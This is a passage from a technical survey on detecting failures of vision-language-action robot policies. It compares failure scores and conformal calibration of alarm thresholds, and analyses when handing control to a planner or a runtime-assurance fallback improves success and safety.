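In a flow policy, the features depend on the random noise as well as on the scene. Seligmann and colleagues remove the effect of the noise by always computing the features from the same noise sample. They also keep a separate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for each step of the chunk and use the largest distance. Preparing these statistics took about an hour per policy on one of their tasks, but at run time the method adds one forward pass, which can run in parallel with the normal one.

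Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar a scene is, but an unfamiliar scene may be harmless. A new tablecloth can change the features a lot without affecting the grasp, which causes a false alarm. A missed failure is worse for an arbiter. If the gripper closes a centimetre beside the block in a scene that looks like the training data, the features may hardly change, and the arbiter may not detect the failure.

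FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), compared many scores for detecting failure that need no examples of failure. According to Gu and colleagues, two neural networks that learn what normal data look like, RND and LogpZO, performed best. Those tests used policies trained for a single task. A general-purpose policy constantly meets new tasks, and Gu and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't treat every new task as a failure.

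Their alternative, SAFE, learns from failures directly. It is a small classifier that takes in the policy's features $e_\tau$ at each query $\tau$ and adds up its outputs over the run:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Here $g$ is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ maps its output to between 0 and 1. If the classifier outputs 0.1 at each of ten queries, and 0.9 at each of the next five after the robot drops a pot, the score rises from 1.0 to 5.5. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones, so someone only has to label each run as a success or failure, not mark when it failed. The classifier adds less than a millisecond per query. Because every term is positive, the score can't fall if the policy recovers, which makes it awkward for deciding when to hand control back to the policy. A second version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a recurrent network,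 and its score can fall.

### How well SAFE works on new tasks

Gu and colleagues tested three VLA policies: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. In simulation they used the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10, with 50 runs each and three tasks held out, and eight tasks from another benchmark, SimplerEnv, with 100 runs each and one of four tasks held out for each of two robots. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST did 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each. Three of the 13 were held out, and Gu and colleagues repeated the split five times. These are the ROC-AUC values:

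| Failure score | Simulation, held-out tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 62% | 54% | 49% |
| Spread of ten chunks | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| Overlap of chunks, one sample | 74% | 45% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% | 76% | 54% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| LogpZO | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| SAFE, two-layer network | 78% | 87% | 64% |
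| SAFE, LSTM | 77% | 77% | 59% |

(The simulation averages cover only those policies to which a score applies. The distance and LogpZO scores here also use failed runs, unlike their original versions.)

SAFE has the highest averages, but the last column matters most for a robot in a new home. SAFE scores 64% there, which means it ranks a failed run and a successful run the wrong way round in about one comparison in three. Its lead over plain nearest-neighbour distance is four points, less than the variation between the five splits. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks fail in too many different ways. In some of the simulations, failed runs from different tasks ended up in the same region of feature space, while on the real arm failures and successes were mixed together.

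To judge how early the alarms came, a person watched the failed runs and marked the moment they would have taken over. In the simulations with π0 and π0-FAST, SAFE often raised the alarm before that moment. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step.

An alarm that early can hardly be a reaction to a mistake, since the robot has barely moved. It presumably reflects something about the starting scene or the task that tends to lead to failure. That would be more useful for deciding which controller should start the job than for deciding when a planner should interrupt. Gu and colleagues show two examples from the real arm. In one, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in the other it was correct but came after the object had slipped out of the gripper, too late to save the grasp.

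### Two scores combined

Seligmann and colleagues combine the overlap score with the Mahalanobis distance. Their detector, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm when either score reaches its own threshold:

$$s^{\text{overlap}}_t \ge \tau_{\text{overlap}} \quad\text{or}\quad s^{\text{distance}}_t \ge \tau_{\text{distance}}.$$

Raising an alarm when either score flags a failure catches more failures than using one score, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose the two scores err independently. If they miss 30% and 40% of failures, together they miss 12%. If each raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, together they raise one in almost 10%.

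Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real-world tasks. Blocks and Stack T need high precision, and Kitchen and Drawer have many stages. In Cups, the demonstrations show more than one way to do the task, and in Mixer, the policy has to follow the instruction. They fine-tuned two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, and ran each about 80 times. They graded the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. A perfect detector would have an area of 1.

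| Task | X-VLA: overlap | X-VLA: distance | X-VLA: either | π0.5: overlap | π0.5: distance | π0.5: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
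| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The results from Seligmann and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only the combination is reliable across tasks. For π0.5, the overlap score alone averages 0.83 over the six tasks and the combination averages 0.77, mostly because the distance score did poorly on Kitchen. For X-VLA, the two averages are about the same.

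The case for combining the overlap and distance scores is stronger at fixed thresholds. On Drawer with X-VLA, the overlap score caught 40% of the failures and the distance score caught 96%. On Kitchen with π0.5, the overlap score caught 89% and the distance score caught 1%. Running both makes sense when it isn't clear in advance which one suits the task. The overlap score did best when the robot moved jerkily, while the distance score tended to do better when the policy retried the same action endlessly or fell back on a default motion that didn't fit the scene.

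The distance score also tends to raise an alarm sooner. Seligmann and colleagues measure the fraction of a run that passes before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 1, and average it over the useful thresholds. For X-VLA, the average is about 0.22 with the overlap score alone and 0.19 with both scores. For π0.5, it is 0.31 either way.

Running both scores lengthened each query from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5. The other methods in the test drew 32 samples per query and were too slow to run live, so Seligmann and colleagues computed their scores afterwards from recordings. The extra computation didn't reliably help, since one of these methods, STAC, averaged 0.78 for π0.5, about as good as the two scores combined, but 0.48 for X-VLA.

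These grades are much higher than those in SAFE's real-arm test, but the two aren't comparable. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on the test tasks and computed the normal features from the same data, so the detector was never tested on a new task. They also note that both scores can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores the instruction, since its features and plans may stay consistent.

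### A vision-language model as judge

A robot can carry the wrong block with a smooth, familiar motion, so detecting the error requires comparing the motion with the instruction. A separate vision-language model (VLM) could do this. Sentinel paired its overlap score with a VLM that answered questions about video of the run, and MPVI uses a similar method to check whether a subtask is finished.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, place the judge before the action. Their robot draws ten candidate motions from its policy, a diffusion policy in their tests. A learned world model predicts the camera images that each motion would lead to, and a VLM describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The VLM then picks the description that fits the instruction $L$, or "none of the above". With $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$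 for the descriptions, a natural failure score is

$$s = P_{\text{VLM}}(\text{none of the above} \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_K, L).$$

On its own, the VLM judge is overconfident. For example, one instruction was to put the block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side. If all ten sampled motions lead to the right-hand hole, the VLM strongly favours that hole and does not account for the possibility that the user is left-handed. Agreement between the samples and the judge therefore does not guarantee that the choice is correct.

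Yuan and colleagues reduce the overconfidence by making the VLM list possible meanings $\theta$ of the instruction first, and then averaging over them:

$$P(y \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_K, L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_K, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L).$$

Suppose the VLM gives "right-handed" a probability of 0.9 and "left-handed" 0.1, and gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.05 for a right-handed user and 0.95 for a left-handed one. The total probability of "none of the above" is then $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$, nearly three times the 0.05 it would get if the VLM considered only right-handed users.

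Conformal prediction on 80 example scenes sets a cutoff that determines which options remain. If only one motion remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, and if only "none" remains, it asks a person to correct the motion by remote control.

When a real arm had to place a cup in one of two bins, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of runs, whether the instructions were clear or ambiguous (20 runs each). An earlier system with an uncalibrated judge succeeded in 80% of runs with clear instructions but only 50% with ambiguous ones. The calibrated judge, with questions to the user, reached 85% and 65%. On a block-insertion task, success with ambiguous instructions rose from 40% to 55%. Each of those 15-point gains is three runs out of 20, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though the direction was the same in both tasks and in simulation. Having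 the VLM reason step by step didn't solve the problem, because it tended to find ambiguity everywhere and in some cases asked for clarification nearly every time.

The VLM judges predicted images and one-sentence descriptions, so it cannot detect the error if the world model predicts that a peg will slide into its hole when it would actually jam. Each check also requires ten predicted motions, their descriptions and several VLM queries. The robot made only two or three checks per task, so a block that slips between checks would go unnoticed until the next one.

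### From one score to three responses

A score above the threshold doesn't have to stop the robot. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, add a middle option. Before the robot moves, their system takes image and text features from the VLA policy's backbone, joins them into one vector and compresses it to 64 numbers $z$. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three clusters fitted to the training data:

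$$s = \min_{k}\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)}.$$

Several clusters suit a policy that has learned several kinds of task, because a single average over all the tasks may lie where no real task does. A small network uses the score $s$ to choose one of three decisions. "Act" starts the policy, and "abstain" refuses the task. For "think", the backbone describes the scene and the subgoals, and the robot adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. If the new score still isn't good enough for "act", the robot abstains.

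Izzo and colleagues ran 90 trials with this system and 90 without it on a real arm using SmolVLA. Without it, the robot attempted every task, succeeding 40 times and failing 50 times. With it, the robot refused 40 tasks and succeeded at 48 of the 50 it attempted. Failures fell from 50 to 2, mostly because the robot attempted fewer tasks, while successes rose only from 40 to 48. Izzo and colleagues count 34 of the 40 refusals as preventing a failure, so the other six were unnecessary.

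In simulation, 641 of 682 refusals prevented a failure, but 431 of the refusals came on variants with moved objects or changed tasks, where the policies rarely succeeded anyway. For π0 on LIBERO, Izzo and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 92% for their score and 82% for SAFE. However, SAFE was designed to follow a run as it unfolds, while their score is used to decide only once.

The decision delays the first movement by about half a second for "act" and 1.6 seconds for "think". The system does nothing after that, so it won't react if the gripper drops the block or someone moves the box. The "think" category also has a weak basis, because Izzo and colleagues had few real examples of tasks that extra reasoning would rescue and so trained it on artificial mixtures of the features from successful and failed runs.

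### Which doubts could a planner cure?

A high failure score can have several causes, and a planner is the right remedy for only some of them.

Sometimes the instruction is ambiguous. If there are two red blocks on the table, "put the red block in the box" could mean either one. A planner can't choose between them, so the robot has to ask the user. Scores from the policy's actions can't reliably detect this ambiguity. If the sampled chunks split between the two blocks, their spread rises just as it would for a difficult grasp, and if they all go to the nearer block, it stays low. Text features alone don't help much either. Izzo and colleagues found them the weakest basis for their decision, because the instructions in robot data are so repetitive.

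The uncertainty can also be about the action, for example when there is only one red block but the policy keeps missing it. Returning the gripper to a hover pose helps if the approach caused the misses, but not if the block is too slippery or the policy has never learned the grasp. In those cases, a person has to take over or the robot has to stop.

Whether a planner can bring the robot back to familiar conditions depends on what is unfamiliar. If the arm has drifted into a posture that never occurred in the demonstrations, a planner can move it back, and the features should return to normal. If the object itself is new, moving the arm will not make it familiar. The Mahalanobis distance may rise by the same amount in both cases. An arbiter could tell the two cases apart by also comparing the joint angles with those in the demonstrations, since the robot measures its joints directly.

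None of these scores triggered a planner in the tests above, so the case for using them that way rests more on reasoning than on evidence so far. Gu and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues scored runs without interrupting them, Izzo and colleagues' robot refused the task, and Yuan and colleagues' robot asked a person.

With the five matching grasps at 30 centimetres, a planner with a depth camera could easily correct the error by moving the gripper above the block's true position at 36 centimetres. But neither score would trigger a switch to the planner, because the samples agree with each other and so do successive chunks. SkipVLA's fixed rule would handle this case better because the planner makes every approach.

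## At what level of doubt should the learned policy yield?

A failure score needs a threshold before it can trigger a handoff. If the threshold is too low, the arbiter interrupts runs that were going well, and if it is too high, the alarm comes late or never. Conformal prediction can set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, using only recordings of successful runs. It doesn't measure whether handing over at that threshold helps, because that depends on how often the policy succeeds by itself and on what the fallback can rescue.

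### From past runs to a threshold

The recipe starts with $n$ successful runs of the learned policy, recorded with the arbiter switched off. For each run $i$, note the peak of its failure score, $M_i = \max_t s_t^{(i)}$, and sort the peaks from low to high. For a false-alarm target $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 runs and a target of 5%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak.

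This works because, if the policy completes one more run under the same conditions, the new peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. That assumes the order of the 100 runs makes no difference to their statistics, a property called exchangeability. The new peak triggers an alarm only if it lies above the 95th of the old peaks, in one of the top five places, so the probability of an alarm is 5 in 100. In general, this probability is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. The argument holds for any failure score, even one that does not predict failure.

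With only 10 runs, $k = \lceil 11 \times 0.95 \rceil = 11$, and there is no 11th peak. Even the highest of the ten peaks is too low a threshold, since a new successful run would exceed it with probability 1/11, or 9%. No finite threshold meets the target, so an arbiter that follows the formula never acts. A finite threshold requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ runs, which is 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs for each test on a real arm, so no finite threshold existed for targets below about 7%.

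The recipe uses each run's peak score because a single alarm is enough to interrupt a run. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of 20 checks would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Scores within a run are correlated, so the true probability is lower by an unknown amount. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this problem by calibrating on whole runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs, but separately for each task, and sets the threshold at the 90% quantile of the peak scores.

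### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be above the highest score in normal runs, which may occur in the middle of a grasp. That makes it too lenient during the approach, when scores are usually low. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that its scores vary considerably within a run and are often lowest at the start.

Functional conformal prediction, the method that *SAFE* uses, lets the threshold follow the normal course of the score. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, spell out the steps. They use 30% of the successful calibration runs to compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and its typical spread $\sigma_t$. For each remaining run $j$, they compute the largest deviation from the average, measured in units of the spread:

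$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

If $h$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these deviations, the threshold at step $t$ is

$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + h\,\sigma_t.$$

Each run again gives a single number, so the ranking argument still holds with $D_j$ in place of the peak. *Foresight* (2026) also scales the margin with the spread, while *SAFECAST* (2026) adds the same margin at every step.

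Suppose $h = 2$. If the average score during the approach is 0.10 with a spread of 0.03, the threshold there is 0.16. If the average during the grasp is 0.30 with a spread of 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.50. A score of 0.25 then triggers an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp.

Taking the 95th percentile of the scores separately at each step also gives a threshold that varies over time, but false alarms can again add up over the many checks in a run. The guarantee in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* doesn't cover this method.

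Whether a time-varying threshold works better than a constant one depends on the score. Park and colleagues compared the two by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone. For π0 on new simulated tasks, the time-varying threshold reached 89% and the constant one 70%. For OpenVLA, both reached 83%. Podolinsky and colleagues found that the constant threshold worked better with their own detector. At a 20% false-alarm target on familiar tasks, it caught 73% of failures by the time they happened, while the time-varying one caught 54%. Their actual false-alarm rates were 19% and 18%, respectively.

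A constant threshold works better when run lengths vary a lot. Step 200 may fall in the grasp of a fast run and in the approach of a slow one, so an average over all runs at step 200 describes neither phase. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold for this reason, citing their Drawer task. Park and colleagues extend short runs by repeating the last score, which lets them compute the formula but doesn't line up the phases. A constant threshold also suits small calibration sets, because it doesn't require setting runs aside to calculate the average and the spread. An arbiter that already tracks task phases could use one constant threshold per phase, though it would have to divide the 5% among them.

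### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% is an average over all the runs that the calibration set represents. If the set mixes blocks and cups, the rate might be 1% for blocks and 9% for cups. It is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers could have collected, though in practice they collect only one. With 99 runs and the threshold at the 95th peak, about 44% of calibration sets would give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 1 in 40 would give a rate above 10%. In the experiments of *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), the average over many calibration sets met the bound, but many individual detectors violated it.

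The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures. An arbiter that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs would meet the target exactly, but it would miss 95% of the failures. Bounding misses requires recordings of failures, which most of these methods are designed to do without. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead calibrates on states in which a person flagged an error, and raises an alert whenever the robot comes close enough to one of them. The guarantee then bounds the share of errors that occur without a warning, but there are more false alarms.

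New tasks break the assumption behind the ranking argument, since their scores needn't resemble the old ones. Park and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones. They say exchangeability then holds only approximately, though the scores of their successful runs looked similar on both. Podolinsky and colleagues saw a much larger effect with a constant conformal threshold and a 20% target, as their detector raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones. Scores can also drift slowly on a single task. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave as reasons to recalibrate during long deployments.

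The arbiter itself also changes the conditions. The calibration runs show the policy working alone, so the guarantee covers the first alarm of a run, because until then the policy has worked alone in the new run too. Once a planner has lifted the gripper and handed control back, the robot may be in states that no calibration run contains, and a second alarm has no known error rate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) puts this into a formula for missed failures when a fallback is in use:

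$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

Here $\delta$ is the target, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of calibration scores, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the faulty runs in deployment, $P'$, differ from those in calibration, $P$. With $\delta = 0.05$, 99 scores and a distance of 0.2, the bound is 26%, most of which comes from the change in conditions. The distance is hard to measure, so the formula is more useful as a warning than for computing a rate. Engineers can reduce the mismatch by recording calibration runs with the fallback switched on.

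### Bounding both kinds of error

Podolinsky and colleagues built a detector called VLA-TuG, a small network that reads the policy's internal features, and calibrated it on both successful and failed runs. The user sets two targets: a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$, and a minimum share $\beta$ of failures that the detector must flag by the time they happen. A statistical method called Learn-then-Test then checks 181 candidate thresholds and accepts only those for which the calibration results would be very unlikely if either target were violated.

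With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 20%, VLA-TuG accepts a threshold only if six or fewer of those runs cross it. If the threshold's true false-alarm rate were 20%, about 16 runs would cross it, and the chance of six or fewer would be 0.18%, which is within the method's limit of 0.25%. The ordinary conformal threshold for the same target lets 15 of the 80 runs cross. VLA-TuG's stricter test gives a stronger guarantee. With a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration set, every accepted threshold meets both targets on runs like those in the set. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

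Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 14 times in simulation, with different training data or held-out tasks, and counted how often the false-alarm target held on new tasks:

| False-alarm target | VLA-TuG found a threshold | Target held, where found | Target held, constant conformal | Target held, time-varying conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
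| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues report that the bounds remain valid in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of the seven repetitions in which VLA-TuG found a threshold; it found none in the other seven. The 21% leaves out the baselines' best results, which were 50% and 36% at the 10% target and 29% at the 15% target. The gap is still large at targets of 20% and above. VLA-TuG's target for early detection, which the baselines lack, held on new tasks in 57% to 90% of the repetitions with a threshold.

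Most of the advantage seems to come from the safety margin. On new tasks, VLA-TuG's threshold for a 20% target gave 15.5% false alarms and caught 37% of failures in time. The constant conformal threshold for a 10% target, applied to the same network's scores, gave 15.6% and 35%. These averages cover different sets of repetitions, but they suggest that an engineer could get a similar arbiter by choosing a stricter target. Learn-then-Test is still useful because it sets the margin from the data and certifies no threshold when the data can't support the targets. The real arm had too few successful runs to certify any threshold, so this comparison comes from simulation alone.

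### Do the alarms come in time?

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to time alarms more accurately by training a detector with labels that mark the moment a run goes wrong. SAFE doesn't use such labels. Ma, Liu and Zhu had people label 15% of the training runs, and tested the detector on simulated tasks with π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, using a time-varying conformal threshold at 15 settings of $\alpha$ between 2% and 90%. At the most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average start of failure.

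This is encouraging, but an average can hide many late alarms, and Ma and colleagues picked the best setting using results from the test tasks themselves. FailureSpot also did much worse when Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, since there was no public code. On one set of new simulated tasks, the rebuilt version scored 20% for early detection, compared with 40% for SAFE. Some of that gap may come from differences between the rebuilt version and the original.

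When Park and colleagues' detector caught a failure, its alarm came, on average, between 2% and 8% of the run's length before the failure began. In a 30-second run, that is 0.6 to 2.4 seconds, which would be ample for a planner that needs milliseconds. The two-layer version of SAFE raised its alarms 27% of the run's length after the failure began for OpenVLA on new tasks. A language model, GPT-5.2, marked the start of each failure from video, and four human raters agreed with it in 91% of their ratings.

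Early detection of failures is still poor when a real arm does new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught in time over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE's recurrent version 25%. A detector that flagged runs at random as soon as they started would score 20%. In simulation, VLA-TuG scored 39% to 48% on new tasks.

### When does a handoff pay?

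Whether a handoff raises the success rate depends on five quantities:

- $s$, the success rate of the policy working alone
- $d$, the share of failing runs that the arbiter catches in time
- $f$, the share of good runs that it interrupts
- $q$, the chance that the fallback rescues a failing run
- $g$, the chance that an interrupted good run still succeeds

Without the arbiter, a fraction $1-s$ of runs fail. The arbiter catches $d$ of them and the fallback rescues $q$ of those, which adds $(1-s)\,d\,q$ to the success rate. Of the good runs, the arbiter interrupts $f$, and a share $1-g$ of these then fail, which subtracts $s\,f\,(1-g)$. The gain is therefore

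$$\Delta = (1-s)\,d\,q - s\,f\,(1-g).$$

Suppose the robot does 1,000 runs with $s = 0.80$, $d = 0.7$, $f = 0.1$, $q = 0.4$ and $g = 0.7$. The policy alone would fail 200 times. The arbiter catches 140 of these runs, and the fallback rescues 56 of them. The arbiter also interrupts 80 of the 800 good runs, and 24 of those fail as a result. The net gain is 32 successful runs, or 3.2 percentage points.

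With $s = 0.95$, only 50 runs fail. The arbiter catches 35 of them, and the fallback rescues 14. But the arbiter now interrupts 95 good runs and causes about 28 of them to fail, so the same detector and fallback lower the success rate by about 1.5 points.

Setting $\Delta > 0$ and solving for $f$ gives the highest false-alarm rate at which handoffs still pay:

$$f < \frac{1-s}{s}\cdot\frac{d\,q}{1-g}.$$

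With the same $d$, $q$ and $g$, the limit is 23% for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, 4.9% at 95% and 0.9% at 99%. A better policy needs a more precise detector because fewer of its runs need rescuing and more could be spoiled by a false alarm. Such a detector also takes more data to calibrate. A false-alarm target of 0.9% requires over 100 successful calibration runs before a finite threshold exists.

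At $s = 0.80$, 140 of the 220 alarms (64%) come in runs that would fail without a handoff, compared with 35 of 130 (27%) at $s = 0.95$. With these values of $q$ and $g$, handoffs increase the expected number of successful runs only if more than 43% of the alarms are correct, since each correct alarm saves 0.4 runs on average and each false one loses 0.3.

VLA-TuG's error rates on new tasks, at the 20% target, can stand in for $d$ and $f$, giving $d = 0.37$ and $f = 0.155$. With $q$ and $g$ as before, handoffs help any policy that succeeds less than about 76% of the time. The policy in that simulation succeeded in 42% of runs, so handoffs would raise its success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time, like π0.5 on the simulated tasks that Agrawal and colleagues used, would lose 4 to 5 points. These figures are only illustrative, because Podolinsky and colleagues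 did not measure $q$ or $g$ and showed only a few corrected runs as examples.

Handoffs can become worthwhile without a better detector if interruptions rarely spoil a good run, because false alarms then matter less. Raising $g$ from 0.7 to 0.9 turns the loss at $s = 0.95$ into a gain of about half a point. A fallback that backs the gripper off a little and lets the policy try again probably has a high $g$. One that stops the robot and ends the task has $q = g = 0$, so it can only lower the success rate, but it may still be useful if failures do damage.

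### Weighting the errors by their cost

The gain formula counts a cup left on the table and a cup broken on the floor as the same failure. We can separate them by assigning a penalty of 1 to a task left undone after a handoff and a penalty of $C$ to a failure that the arbiter misses. We assume that a timely handoff always prevents the damage, even when the fallback can't finish the task.

Suppose the robot is in a run that will fail with probability $p$. Leaving the policy in command costs $pC$ on average. Handing over costs $p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-g)$. The policy should therefore yield when

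$$p > \frac{1-g}{C+q-g}.$$

If a missed failure only leaves a block in the wrong place, $C = 1$, and with $q = 0.4$ and $g = 0.7$ the policy should yield when $p$ is above 43%, as before. The threshold falls to 6.4% if a missed failure means a dropped cup ($C = 5$), and to 0.03% if it means an injured hand ($C = 1{,}000$).

A failure score isn't usually a probability, so the engineer has to estimate $p$ from past runs with similar scores. Suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time, and past runs give these error rates for three thresholds. The last three columns give the total cost of 1,000 runs:

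| Threshold | Failing runs caught in time ($d$) | Good runs interrupted ($f$) | Misplaced block ($C=1$) | Dropped cup ($C=5$) | Injured hand ($C=1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handoffs | 0% | 0% | 50 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2% | **48** | 168 | 30,018 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 10% | 65 | **125** | 15,050 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 35% | 132 | 152 | **5,127** |

The best threshold is 0.9 for the block, 0.7 for the cup and 0.5 for the hand, which agrees with the limits on $p$. Of the runs where doubt peaks above 0.9, 51% would fail without a handoff, so yielding is justified even for the block. Between 0.7 and 0.9, about 16% would fail, which is enough to justify a handoff for the cup but not for the block. Between 0.5 and 0.7, about 4% would fail, which justifies a handoff only for the hand.

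For the hand, even the lowest threshold leaves five missed failures in 1,000 runs, which account for 5,000 of the total cost of 5,127. Lowering the threshold further would reduce missed failures, but eventually the policy would hardly run. It still wouldn't address injuries in runs that complete the task, since those runs count as successes in both $d$ and $f$.

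## When must the learned policy yield however confident it is?

The learned policy must yield before it is too late for the fallback to keep the robot safe, even if the failure score is low. The previous section's analysis can't determine when that is, because it leaves out injuries in runs that complete the task. The arbiter therefore needs a separate safety rule that is based on positions, speeds and distances and does not depend on the policy's confidence.

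Some fighter aircraft already have a rule for when the pilot must yield control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software acted because a collision with the ground was imminent, so it didn't need to estimate how well the pilot was flying.

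Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. A simpler, trusted program monitors an unverified controller and replaces or alters its commands before the machine breaks a safety limit. The unverified controller is a person in this case, and in a robot it would be a VLA policy.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) presented under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". It consists of an unverified complex controller, a verified simple one, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

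*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. The computer runs a fast sorting routine that nobody could verify, checks whether the result is in order, and uses a slow, verified routine if it isn't. A robot often can't check a motor command this way, because there may be no test of its correctness. It can still execute the command safely if the simple controller could recover from the resulting state.

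Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle while the normal software is flying it.

The learned policy must yield before the robot leaves the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the robot safe. A robot can leave this set before it breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

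For a robot that moves in a straight line towards an obstacle, the fallback can be full braking. From speed $v$ with deceleration $a$, the robot needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. If the arbiter checks the clearance $d$ only every $\Delta t$ seconds, the robot also travels $v\,\Delta t$ before the next check. The policy may keep control only if

$$d \;\ge\; v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.25 m to stop. If it checks every 0.05 seconds, it can travel another 0.05 m between checks, so it needs 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 m of clearance. If it checks only once per half-second action chunk, it needs 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 m.

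This calculation assumes that the policy can't exceed 1 m/s. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², it could travel 0.75 m and reach 2 m/s in half a second, then need another 1.00 m to stop, which raises the required clearance to 1.75 m. With checks every 0.05 seconds, the clearance rises only to about 0.36 m. A speed limit in the tracking controller therefore greatly reduces the required clearance when checks are infrequent.

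The arbiter can run its safety check at the rate of the motor commands, though, because the check only reads a distance sensor and compares two numbers. The network may take half a second to produce a new chunk, so running the check only when the policy is queried would waste 45 centimetres.

### Checking for a safe way out at run time

Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in the recoverable set. One formula is enough to prove this for straight-line braking. When an arm has to back out of a cluttered shelf, the natural fallback is a motion planner, and it is much harder to prove that the planner will always find a safe path in time.

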